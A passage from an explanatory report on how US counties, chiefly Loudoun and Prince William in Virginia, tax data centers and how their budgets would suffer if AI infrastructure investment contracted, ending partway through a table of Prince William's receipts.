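# What an AI investment bust would do to the local governments that host data centers

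## How does a data center pay local taxes?

A data center is an industrial building full of servers, which are computers that store, process and send data for websites, banks, government offices and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It also holds the equipment that powers and cools the servers. The largest operators, which the industry calls hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and demand for AI has led them to build many more data centers.

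Data centers in the United States pay taxes to the local governments where they are located, and some counties now rely heavily on this revenue. A contraction, meaning a sustained fall in spending on new data centers and servers for any reason, would affect these counties largely by reducing their tax revenue. The size and timing of the losses would depend on which taxes the data centers pay and which governments collect them. Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, is the best-documented case.

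### What there is to tax

For tax purposes, a data center has four parts: the land, the building, the power and cooling equipment, and the servers. According to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a December 2024 report by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, construction accounted for about 20 percent of what companies invested in the state's data centers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and computing and mechanical equipment for 68 percent. Companies typically replace the computers, the most expensive part of the site, every five years.

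When the operator owns the site, one company holds all four parts and receives every tax bill. On a leased site, the landlord usually owns the land and building, and the tenants bring their own servers. A colocation data center, which rents space to many customers, often has 20 or more tenants, each paying tax on its own machines. A hyperscaler may also rent a whole building from a developer.

Either the landlord or the tenant can own a data center's power and cooling equipment. In Prince William County, a large data center market near Washington, the tax treatment depends on the lease. If the lease lets the tenant take the chillers, generators and batteries away at the end, the tenant pays tax on them as business equipment, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2025). Otherwise the county counts them as part of the real estate.

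### The yearly taxes on property

The real property tax is a yearly local tax on land, buildings and anything fixed to them. The tax office assesses the property's value and applies a rate, which Virginia counties quote in dollars per $100 of value. In most states, the county, the city, the school district and special districts for services such as fire protection can each set a rate, and the owner pays all of them (rickecon, *Introducing DataCenterAtlas.org*). Virginia is simpler because its school boards cannot levy taxes and rely on the county for a share of what it collects.

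Prince William estimates the value of a data center's land and bare building from the rent they could earn. It subtracts running costs from that rent and divides the result by the yearly return that investors expect. Net rent of $12 million and an expected return of 6 percent would give a value of $200 million. The county then adds the power and cooling equipment at replacement cost, less wear, as a 2022 state law requires. The assessed value therefore depends partly on the rental market and partly on construction prices.

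The equipment tax is the yearly local tax on movable business property, here mainly servers. Virginia calls it the business tangible (or personal) property tax. Each year the company reports what it paid for its machines and when it bought them. The county taxes only a percentage of that price, using a depreciation schedule that sets the percentage by the machine's age. In Prince William, a server is taxed on 50 percent of its price in the first tax year after purchase and on 5 percent once it is five years old.

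Counties choose their own rates and schedules. JLARC calculated that various Virginia counties would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from the same $150 million of computers. Some counties had cut their rates to attract the industry. Prince William taxed computers at $1.25 per $100 until 2019 and has since raised the rate in steps to $4.50. Ohio and Illinois do not tax ordinary business equipment. Maine also exempted it, but a recent law ended the exemption for data centers.

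### Taxes on purchases, power and construction

Sales tax is due once, when the company buys something, and most of it goes to the state. In Virginia, the state receives 4.3 percent of the price and the locality 1 percent, and some regions add between 0.7 and 1.7 percent. Most large data centers pay none of this on their equipment, because Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales and use tax. JLARC counted 34 states with such an exemption. Companies save again each time they replace their equipment. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group, that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment.

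A state can lose money on this exemption while a county gains. In fiscal 2023 Virginia's exemption saved companies $928.6 million, of which about $683 million would have gone to the state. The counties also gave up their small share, but those with a high equipment tax could tax the same servers every year afterward. The state has no such tax. It collects other revenue from the activity the exemption encourages, but JLARC estimates that this is only 48 cents for each dollar the state gives up.

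Taxes on electricity can go to state or local governments. Many cities and counties add a charge to power bills, and in 2026 Virginia's legislature created a state tax on the power that data centers use. Tony Howard, who heads the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce and opposes the tax, puts the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to almost $1 million a year for every 10 megawatts a site draws around the clock. Most of the money will come from sites in Loudoun and Prince William counties, but the state plans to spend part of it on transit and schools in neighboring places, according to Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*.

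A county also collects some revenue only during construction, from permit and inspection fees, taxes on land sales, and its share of sales tax on what the builders spend nearby. Constructing a data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak. The revenue from construction is small compared with property taxes. Prince William collected $465.9 million from data centers in 2025, and only $2.7 million of that came from fees and business licenses, including those unrelated to construction. But construction revenue would be the first to stop if companies stopped building.

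### One year's taxes on a $1 billion site

Suppose a company finishes a $1 billion data center in December and owns all of it. The land cost $100 million, the building $200 million, the power and cooling equipment $200 million and the servers $500 million, which is close to the proportions JLARC found. The tax office values everything but the servers at cost. Suppose also that the site could be in either of two counties, identical except that the first taxes servers and the second does not. Both charge $0.85 per $100 on real property, which is Prince William's rate for fiscal 2027 according to Occoquan District's *The FY27 Budget Falls Short*, a county supervisor's commentary. The first also taxes servers at Prince William's rate of $4.50 per $100, applied to half their price.

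| Part of the site | Cost | Tax where servers are taxable | Tax where they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $100 million | $0.85 million | $0.85 million |
| Building | $200 million | $1.70 million | $1.70 million |
| Power and cooling | $200 million | $1.70 million | $1.70 million |
| Servers | $500 million | $11.25 million | none |
| Total | $1 billion | $15.50 million | $4.25 million |

The first county collects more than three times as much as the second, but it has more to lose because nearly three-quarters of that money comes from machines that the company can remove or decide not to replace.

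If the data center were leased, and the tenant owned the power and cooling equipment and could remove it, Prince William would tax that equipment as business equipment. In 2025, that meant a rate of $3.70 per $100 on 85 percent of the price in the first year. The tax on the same chillers and generators would then be about $6.3 million instead of $1.7 million.

Without an exemption, sales tax on the $700 million of equipment would be at least 5.3 percent in Virginia, or $37.1 million, with $30.1 million going to the state and $7 million to the county. With the exemption, neither government collects any of it. A county that taxes servers makes up its $7 million from that tax within the first year, while the state has to wait for income tax and other indirect receipts.

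Outside the United States, the yearly tax on a data center more often leaves out the servers. In England, for instance, companies pay business rates on the rental value of their premises, and councils share the proceeds with the national government. Where national grants also pay for most schools and local services, as in much of Europe, losing a data center would reduce the local budget by less.

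### Agreements that change the bill

Companies often negotiate these amounts down before they build. A tax abatement is an agreement to waive part or all of a property tax for a set number of years. rickecon estimates that a $14.7 billion site proposed in Box Elder County, Utah, would still pay $37.1 million a year after a 75 percent exemption. Under a payment in lieu of taxes, the company pays an agreed yearly sum instead of the normal property tax. The owner of the invented site might promise the second county a flat $3 million a year for 15 years. Under tax increment financing, the government borrows money for public works and plans to repay it from the extra property tax it expects the project to bring. For example, a county might borrow $20 million to build a road and a water main to the site.

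Money that no such agreement has committed mostly goes into the general fund, the main account a local government uses to pay for everyday services. Schools are usually the largest expense. Prince William passes 57 percent of its general revenue to its schools. The chair of its school board expected well over $200 million of a $2.2 billion school operating budget to come from data centers, according to the public radio report *Virginia school systems face dramatically different budget situations* (WVTF, 2026).

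### Why the sites cost a county so little

A new employer normally brings costs along with taxes, because its workers use the roads and send children to the schools. A data center adds less to these costs because it has few workers. JLARC puts the number at about 50 for a 250,000-square-foot building, or one per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 at some distribution centers. According to Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), the buildings also have their own security and fire suppression systems and get few visitors.

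Loudoun County, Prince William's neighbor and the largest data center market, estimates that it receives $26 in tax for every $1 of services it provides to data centers, according to *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, a post on the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion. Sky Island AI's *Loudoun County Data Center Growth & Energy Constraints*, a machine-written summary of a 2024 white paper by Mike Turner, a member of the county's governing board, gives a similar figure for data centers, 4 cents of services per dollar of tax, compared with 25 cents for ordinary businesses. Both estimates come from county officials and cover only the county's own spending, so they leave out effects such as noise or higher power bills.

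Data centers need few county services, so when one closes, the county saves only about 4 cents for each dollar of tax it loses. The county would save more if an ordinary employer closed, because some of the workers would move away and stop using its services.

### How school aid offsets gains and losses

Most states give more school aid to places with less taxable wealth, so a county that gains data centers can lose some aid. Virginia first calculates the cost of the staffing and support that state standards require in each school system. The state pays part of that cost from a share of sales tax revenue and splits the rest with the county according to a number called the Local Composite Index.

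According to Fiscal Analytics' *Understanding the Local Composite Index* (2023), the state compares the county with Virginia as a whole on the market value of its real property (weighted 50 percent), its residents' income (40 percent) and its taxable retail sales (10 percent). It makes the comparison per pupil, weighted two-thirds, and per resident, weighted one-third. It then multiplies the result by 0.45, because localities together pay 45 percent of these costs. A county that is average in every respect has an index of 0.45 and pays 45 percent.

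If new data centers raise such a county's real property value, per pupil and per resident, to 20 percent above the state average and nothing else changes, its index rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.045. On $100 million of shared school costs, the county owes $49.5 million instead of $45 million, and the state pays $4.5 million less.

Actual changes vary a good deal. In the House Appropriations Committee's *K-12 Rebenchmarking Update* (2025), the local share of school costs in Mecklenburg, a rural county where Microsoft has a large campus, rises from 0.3893 to 0.5018 for 2026–28, so the county must pay about $11 million more for every $100 million of shared costs. Data centers probably explain much of the increase, but the committee gives no cause, and the share rose almost as much in Essex County, which is not among the state's established data center markets. Loudoun's share rose only from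 0.5518 to 0.5728 and Prince William's from 0.3631 to 0.3767. Both counties have far more pupils and residents over whom to spread the new value.

The index also leaves out the servers, since its real property measure covers only land, buildings and fixtures. It therefore counts the hypothetical site at $500 million, and the $11.25 million that the first county collects on the servers does not reduce the county's state aid. A bill to count all local revenue from data centers, including equipment tax, failed in Virginia's House of Delegates in February 2026 (LegiList, *Local composite index school funding formula; data center revenue*, 2026).

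In a contraction, the same calculation would help the county, but only after a delay. The state resets the index every two years using data from about three years earlier. It used 2021 data for the 2024–26 index, according to the Virginia Department of Education, and 2023 data for the current one, as school officials in Nottoway County told The Courier-Record. If that pattern holds, a fall in real property values in 2027 would not bring a county more aid until mid-2030, and a fall in its equipment tax revenue would not bring any.

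## How much do local budgets depend on data centers?

Loudoun County, a Washington suburb of about 430,000 people, expects roughly $1.3 billion in tax from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Among local governments with good public records, it is the most exposed, although published estimates of its dependence range from 38 to 60 percent.

### One county, several percentages

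Most of these estimates are compatible because they divide the same money by different totals. The share is lowest when measured against the general fund, because that fund includes state and federal aid as well as taxes. In February 2025, county administrator Tim Hemstreet put data centers at 38 percent of general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. (Loudoun's fiscal 2026 began on July 1, 2025.) In December 2026, Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue* put the share at about 40 percent.

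Data centers' share is higher when only local taxes are counted, at 45 percent for fiscal 2027, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget*. The coalition is a citizens' group that wants the county to rely less on data centers and more on homeowners, but it works from county figures. Data centers pay almost half of property taxes, which leave out sales tax and business licenses, according to NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*.

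The dollar amounts fit this explanation. If $1.3 billion is 45 percent of local taxes, those taxes total about $2.9 billion. If it is 40 percent of the general fund, the fund totals about $3.25 billion, and aid, fees and other receipts would explain the difference. Data centers would supply 24 percent of the full $5.4 billion budget reported in Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*, but that total also includes state money for schools and borrowing for construction.

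The 60 percent projection has much weaker support. Legally Sociable's blog post *An American county on track to have 60% of revenue come from data centers* quotes an unnamed speaker who said county staff had begun to warn that the budget was heading toward that share. The post cites no staff document, and "budget" could mean any of the totals above. In October 2021, staff recommended that real property tax, from homes and businesses together, should supply about 60 percent of local tax funding, according to Loudoun Coalition's *A Review of the Loudoun County Approved FY2024 Budget* (2023). The two figures may be unconnected.

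The Loudoun Coalition reports that Loudoun County's data center taxes are rising by 14 percent in fiscal 2027 and supplying 69 percent of new tax money, which implies that all other local taxes are growing by about 5 percent. At those rates, data centers would supply more than 60 percent of local taxes in about seven years. But the county is running out of suitable land, so growth will probably slow before then.

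### Receipts by year

The Loudoun Coalition compiled the following figures, in millions of dollars, mostly from adopted budgets. The real property column is its own estimate.

| Fiscal year | Real property tax | Equipment tax | Total | Share of local taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | 83 | 103 | 9% |
| 2017 | 22 | 151 | 173 | 14% |
| 2018 | 27 | 195 | 222 | 16% |
| 2019 | 35 | 258 | 293 | 19% |
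| 2020 | 52 | 313 | 365 | 23% |
| 2021 | 72 | 395 | 467 | 27% |
| 2022 | 77 | 550 | 627 | 33% |
| 2023 | 111 | 576 | 687 | 34% |
| 2024 | 159 | 560 | 719 | 33% |

The table is a better guide to the trend than to actual receipts. The county collected about $423 million for fiscal 2020, including $330 million on computers and $70.4 million on real property, according to Neibauer's *Jaw-dropping numbers*. That is $58 million more than the table shows.

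Loudoun County's receipts from data centers have grown quickly since 2024. County officials cited $1 billion in 2025, and in spring 2026 Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, expected $1.2 billion for the year, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

Land and buildings also provide a larger share of Loudoun's data center revenue than they used to. The county assessed them at $41 billion in 2025, which would yield about $330 million in tax at that year's rate of $0.805 per $100. That is roughly a third of the $1 billion, up from a fifth of the total in 2016. Buildings lose taxable value more slowly than servers, so the revenue is somewhat safer per dollar than it was ten years ago, but the county has much more of it to lose.

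### What Loudoun did with the money

The county cut its real property rate about 30 percent, from $1.145 per $100 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025. The county's economic development office calculates in LoudounPossible's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* that the owner of an average home, assessed at $735,800, now saves $3,531 a year compared with the fiscal 2012 rate of $1.285.

That overstates the benefit, because a county with rising home values can lower its rate without collecting less from each home. Data center money mostly kept bills from rising faster. The average homeowner's bill rose from $5,708 in 2022 to $6,337 in 2024. After inflation, the 2023 bill was about the same as the 2014 bill, according to the Loudoun Coalition.

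Car owners got a clearer tax cut. Loudoun used to tax cars and servers at the same rate, so when it lowered that rate by five cents for fiscal 2024, data centers saved about $6.8 million and residents only $2.6 million. It has since given vehicles their own rate, which falls to $3.09 per $100 of assessed value in 2026 and $2.94 in 2027, while the rate for servers stays at $4.15. The tax on a car assessed at $30,000 drops from $1,245 to $882 by 2027.

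Rizer also credits the industry with helping to pay for 32 schools, one of them a $144 million high school, and for more parks. The county bought Oak Hill, President James Monroe's 1,200-acre estate, for a proposed state park.

The operating budget, which covers everyday spending, also grew by an average of 7.2 percent a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, while the population grew by 1.6 percent. The fiscal 2027 budget adds $105 million for schools, $28.5 million for pay and $30 million to maintain existing services. It also adds jobs. The Blue Ridge Leader puts the number at 188, and the coalition puts it at 234.

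### Why some uses of the money are riskier than others

A county pays to build a park only once, so if data center receipts fall the next year, it can put off the next park. It pays a salary every year and can only stop by cutting the job. A lower tax rate also reduces revenue every year, and supervisors have to vote for a tax increase to get that money back. Megan Bourke, Loudoun's budget director, described the same choice in Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026), saying that a county that runs short can raise more revenue or cut spending.

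Some projects involve both one-off and continuing spending. A county that pays cash for a school building pays for it once, but it needs teachers as soon as the school opens. If the county borrows to build the school, the repayments also continue for years. Loudoun planned to borrow 62 percent of the money for its construction program for fiscal 2023 to 2028. The Loudoun Coalition expected yearly debt payments to rise from $270 million in fiscal 2024 to about $342 million in 2028.

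The fiscal 2027 budget shows how quickly new revenue can turn into permanent commitments. Revenue from data centers grows 14 percent to $1.3 billion, an increase of about $160 million. The budget adds $163.5 million for schools, pay and existing services, and most of that spending will recur. Growth in other taxes paid for some of it, but the county could not have added so much without data centers.

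One cent on the real property tax rate was worth $17.3 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. If data center receipts of $1 billion had fallen by 10 percent, with the whole drop in equipment tax, the county would have had to raise the rate by almost six cents to replace the $100 million. That would have added about $425 a year to the average homeowner's tax bill.

### When the forecasts were wrong

Loudoun used to budget cautiously. For fiscal 2018 it expected $154.9 million in equipment tax and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. In those years supervisors put some of the data center money into one-time spending, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Loudoun’s Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*. Low forecasts worked as an informal reserve, because a bad year would only shrink the surplus available for one-time items.

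By 2021 Loudoun County was trying to forecast its data center tax revenue more closely so that it could spend more of it. That year receipts came in $60 million short, according to Bisnow's *Loudoun County's Data Center Tax Revenue $60M Short Of Projections*. The equipment was worth $1.1 billion less than forecast, which accounts for about $46 million of the gap at a tax rate of $4.20 per $100 of value.

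Officials gave several reasons. The pandemic had disrupted the supply of chips and servers, hyperscalers were putting up buildings with empty space to fill later, and some operators seemed to be keeping their machines longer. Caleb Weitz, then the county's assistant budget director, thought both the pandemic and changes in the industry were responsible. Hemstreet warned that trouble in a single industry could become "a huge budget problem very quickly."

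Data Center Dynamics reported, in an article about Loudoun's plan for a reserve fund, that the county had overestimated its receipts one year because companies upgraded equipment slowly, mainly for lack of grid capacity. The county forecast more cautiously the next year, and Hemstreet told the board it would collect "a lot" more than planned. The article is undated, so the year of the shortfall may be 2021 or a later one.

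Long-range forecasts did worse. In about 2020, Loudoun staff projected that equipment tax alone would bring in $1.37 billion by fiscal 2026, with $1.06 billion as the downside case. Total data center receipts in fiscal 2026 were about $1 billion to $1.2 billion. If some $330 million of that came from real property, equipment tax brought in less than $900 million, below even the downside case, although the industry was booming. A forecast made just before a contraction could miss by more.

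### How other places compare

Prince William County expected to get about 28 percent of its general revenue from data centers this year, which makes it the closest comparison to Loudoun. Elsewhere in Virginia, the expected data center revenue often has not arrived yet.

Davis's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers* reports that Stafford County, south of Prince William, expected its general fund to grow by $163.6 million over five years, with $74.2 million of that, or 45 percent, coming from data centers. The comparable share of growth in Loudoun is 69 percent, while Loudoun's own 45 percent figure is the data center share of all local taxes. Stafford's plan also had school costs rising by $89.2 million, so the county was counting on data center money before it had received much of it.

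Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026) reports a newer Stafford forecast covering five approved campuses. Revenue rises from $5.6 million in fiscal 2026 to $33.3 million in 2028 and $168.4 million in 2034, before the county pays back part of Amazon's taxes under an incentive agreement. If construction runs 6 to 12 months late, the 2028 figure drops to $3.9 million. A county that had hired teachers based on the main forecast would then have a shortfall, even if every campus eventually opened.

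Rural Louisa County, east of Charlottesville, has already cut taxes because of data centers that are not yet running. Its supervisors lowered the personal property rate by 15 percent, from $2.43 to $2.07, in a $201 million budget for 2027, the local news site Cville Right Now reported. The county said early revenue from sites under construction played a major role. Supervisors had advertised a one-time rebate but chose the rate cut because it carries over from year to year, which also makes it riskier if data center revenue falls. But Louisa paid cash for $30 million of construction projects this year, so it will have no debt to repay on those projects if the industry shrinks.

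Leesburg, a town inside Loudoun with its own budget, relies on data centers far less than the county does. It put $2.96 million of data center equipment tax into a $95.2 million general fund, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). About half went to extra street paving, which the town could postpone.

In some states, a fall in data center values would raise homeowners' tax bills before it reduced the local budget. In Washington State, where the small farming town of Quincy has hosted Microsoft data centers since 2007, a city decides how much property tax to raise, within a legal limit, and the assessor then calculates the rate. If the data centers lose value, the rate rises and other property owners pay more. The city loses money only when the rate reaches its legal maximum.

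### A simple measure of exposure

Two numbers from a budget are enough for a rough comparison:

1. **Dependence** is data center revenue divided by general fund revenue. Equipment tax on data centers often has its own line in the budget. Real property tax usually does not, but multiplying the assessed value of the sites by the tax rate gives a fair estimate. Any tax the government has agreed to pay back should come off the total.
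2. **Cushion** is the share of data center revenue that goes to one-off uses, such as construction paid for in cash.

Exposure is dependence multiplied by one minus the cushion. It is the share of the general fund that comes from data centers and is spent on recurring costs. Data center money that replaces revenue lost to a tax cut counts as recurring spending.

Loudoun's dependence on data centers is about 40 percent. The county plans to spend $1.25 billion of local taxes on construction over six years, or about $208 million a year. If all of that money came from data centers, Loudoun could absorb a 16 percent fall in data center revenue by canceling the construction. A deeper fall would affect salaries, services or tax rates. With that 16 percent cushion, the county's exposure would be about 34 percent. Leesburg's dependence is 3.1 percent and its cushion is 49 percent, so its exposure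 is only 1.6 percent.

Stafford County expects $24.5 million from data centers in fiscal 2028 after the payments to Amazon, equal to 7.6 percent of this year's property taxes. Its exposure that year could be close to zero if supervisors spend the money on one-off projects, or as much as about 7 percent if they spend it on salaries and tax cuts.

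## What would a contraction in AI investment look like to a county?

How much a county would lose in a contraction depends on what companies stop doing. They could cancel announced projects, stop building but keep their existing sites running, stop replacing servers, or leave their sites altogether. People call all of these a "bust", but each affects different taxes.

| What companies do | What the county loses | What the county still collects |
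|---|---|---|
| Cancel announced projects | Only revenue it expected | All current taxes |
| Stop building, but run existing sites | Permit fees, sales tax on builders' spending, growth in property taxes | Real property and equipment tax on existing sites |
| Stop replacing servers | A growing part of the equipment tax, and any sales tax on new servers | Real property tax, taxes on electricity |
| Empty their sites or default | Equipment tax, taxes on electricity, part of the real property tax | Real property tax on a lower value |

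### From canceled plans to empty buildings

A cancellation does the most harm where officials have already planned how to spend the money. Stafford County, for example, is counting on five unfinished campuses.

A halt in building can leave a county short of revenue even if no existing site pays less. If Loudoun's data center receipts had stayed level in fiscal 2027 instead of growing by 14 percent, its local tax revenue would have grown by about 2.7 percent rather than 8.7 percent. The county would have received about $160 million less than it expected, nearly as much as the budget added for schools, pay and existing services.

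If operators stop replacing servers, revenue from the equipment tax falls each year as the machines age, while tax revenue from the buildings stays the same. A county that does not tax servers would lose almost nothing at this stage.

Empty sites would also reduce a county's real property tax revenue. In the earlier Prince William example, $12 million of net rent and a 6 percent return gave the land and bare building a value of $200 million. If the rent fell to $8 million and investors wanted an 8 percent return because the property had become riskier, the value would drop to $100 million and the tax on it would halve.

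Real property tax remains due after an owner defaults. In most states, the county collects overdue property tax from a sale of the property before the mortgage lender gets anything, so it usually receives the money, though late. Tax on servers is harder to collect because a lender can remove the machines and sell them elsewhere.

### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. FactSet's July estimate of nearly $800 billion for the hyperscalers also includes finance leases and customer prepayments, according to *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026).

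Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year. Only part of this money adds to the tax base of American counties, since the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. At Google, about 65 percent of third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35 percent to data centers.

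The four companies used to pay for this easily from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Although the total was still positive, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the latest quarter, so they had to borrow or use savings.

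Amazon, Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Oracle had also committed to $969 billion in future lease payments at the end of 2025, according to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, more than the five companies' total debt as Moody's measures it. Lease commitments have probably grown substantially since. The financial news service 9fin reports that Microsoft's lease commitments outside its balance sheet rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in a single fiscal year.

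### Why spending could fall

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international institution that serves central banks, argues in *Progress and peril* (2026) that AI companies may be racing to invest because they expect only a few firms to dominate the market. Each company has a reason to keep spending, but the more they all spend, the less the industry as a whole gains in the end. In the adverse scenarios of the BIS's model, the industry spends more than it earns back. If returns then disappointed investors, financing could dry up suddenly and the boom could become a "protracted investment bust."

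Two features of the boom could make a fall in investment worse. Shortages of power and chips encourage companies to sign long contracts for future capacity, which they would still have to pay for if demand fell short. Chip makers and hyperscalers also invest in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, which promise to buy chips or computing power from them. Trouble at one company could therefore reduce the income of several others.

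The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. All were based on a real technical breakthrough, and all ended in a reversal of investment and a recession. These cases show that a useful technology can attract too much money, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of a bust because the BIS chose booms that ended in one.

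Moody's work bears more directly on counties. US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. For AI sites, companies now sign shorter, renewable leases that match the useful life of the equipment, typically four to six years for the main components. Meta's lease in Louisiana, for example, has an initial term of four years. Renewing such a lease makes sense only if the company is also willing to buy new hardware. A leased site could therefore go from full to empty without a long period in which old servers still generate some tax revenue.

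Landlords and their lenders accept short leases because the tenant often guarantees the building's value. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, the tenant pays the difference, up to a limit. The county gets no such payment, although its real property tax revenue falls with the building's value.

Most of the new leases will not come up for renewal for some years. Moody's expects companies not to move into some of the buildings for two or three years, and the first equipment would then last another four to six. Many renewal decisions would therefore fall between about 2032 and 2035. Other BIS economists were less worried about the near term. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate, but they thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

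### Why spending may keep rising

The latest company results give no sign of weak demand. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. It has found that customers who spend more on AI also use more of its ordinary storage, networking and computing services.

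Companies are struggling to add capacity fast enough. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests it would have spent the money if it could. While shortages last, a competitor may want the power connection or chips from a canceled project.

Existing contracts also make a sudden stop less likely. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not begun. It may be able to cancel or renegotiate some of these, but companies that have committed this much have a strong reason to keep investing through a weak year or two.

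There is also evidence that AI benefits customers. According to the BIS, studies of individual tasks often find that AI saves workers 20 to 50 percent of their time, although it expects much smaller gains for the whole economy. Both sides can accept that customers want AI now, but they disagree about whether revenue will grow quickly enough to repay the spending before lenders and shareholders lose patience.

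Spending on servers could also fall even if AI succeeds. Meta expects its AI product Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain came from using less computing power, Meta would need roughly ten times the usage to keep the same servers busy. Cheaper AI may well attract that much new use, but server orders could rise or fall.

### A local contraction without a national one

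A county can lose its data center growth during a national boom. In the quarter when the four hyperscalers set their spending record, local opposition stopped 16 projects in the United States, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by the climate company Relae (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

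Other organizations count differently. Data Center Watch, which an analyst at 10a Labs maintains, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) covers January to March, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's figures for the next three months. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition.

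| Compiled by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, reported by TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
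| Relae, reported by McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The dollar amounts are rough. Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Readers also can't subtract these amounts from the hyperscalers' yearly spending, because one project's investment may cover many years.

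Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026). Even without a cancellation, a delay can hurt a county that has already planned to spend the revenue, as Stafford's forecast for late construction showed.

Some governments now act before any company proposes a site. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes moratoria, temporary bans that give officials time to write rules on land, water and power. New York has adopted a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, and Cleveland has paused new standalone data centers. In the November 2026 elections, voters in dozens of cities approved limits or outright bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

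Loudoun faces political limits on new data centers as well as shortages of land and grid capacity. Because older data centers yield less tax, the county has had to keep approving new ones to maintain its revenue, Marketplace reported in October 2026. Many residents object, and one retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. At the earlier estimate of about $425 per homeowner for each 10 percent fall in data center receipts, $1,500 from each homeowner would make up for a fall of about 35 percent.

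The county's finance staff and its critics can plan for this without predicting a national crash. In its *County Fiscal Vision*, the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition, the citizens' group that compiled the table of Loudoun's receipts, urges a gradual move away from data center revenue "as the boom subsides."

Local limits on new data centers would probably harm existing sites less than a national fall in investment would. If Loudoun stopped approving data centers while demand stayed high, space in its existing buildings would become scarcer, and their rents and assessed values might rise. In a national fall, rents would drop and operators would have less reason to buy new servers.

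A company can also change its plans for its own reasons. In November 2026 the Canadian telecommunications company Telus left two planned AI data centers in Vancouver after heavy local opposition and a change in its AI investment strategy (Galea and Castaldo 2026, *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*). The developer, Westbank, plans to continue with a new partner, so the city may still get the buildings. Telus had intended to install about 63,000 Nvidia chips in them over time. If this happened in a Virginia county, the county's tax revenue from the project would depend mostly on how much equipment the new partner installed.

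## How fast would tax receipts fall if companies stopped buying servers?

If companies stopped buying servers but kept their sites open, the equipment tax would fall first, and the county's depreciation schedule would mostly determine how fast. Prince William County publishes enough detail to calculate the rate. The county reports that its tax receipts from data centers rose from $22.9 million in 2016 to $465.9 million in 2025, when computers and real property each supplied a little under half.

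| Tax year | Real property | Computers | Other business equipment | Fees and licenses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.1 million | $9.1 million | $7.3 million | $0.3 million | $22.9 million |
| 2019 | $20.8 million | $20.3 million | $11.1 million | $1.0 million | $53.2 million |
| 2022 | $47.3 million | $40.4 million | $22.0 million | $1.1 million | $110.8 million |
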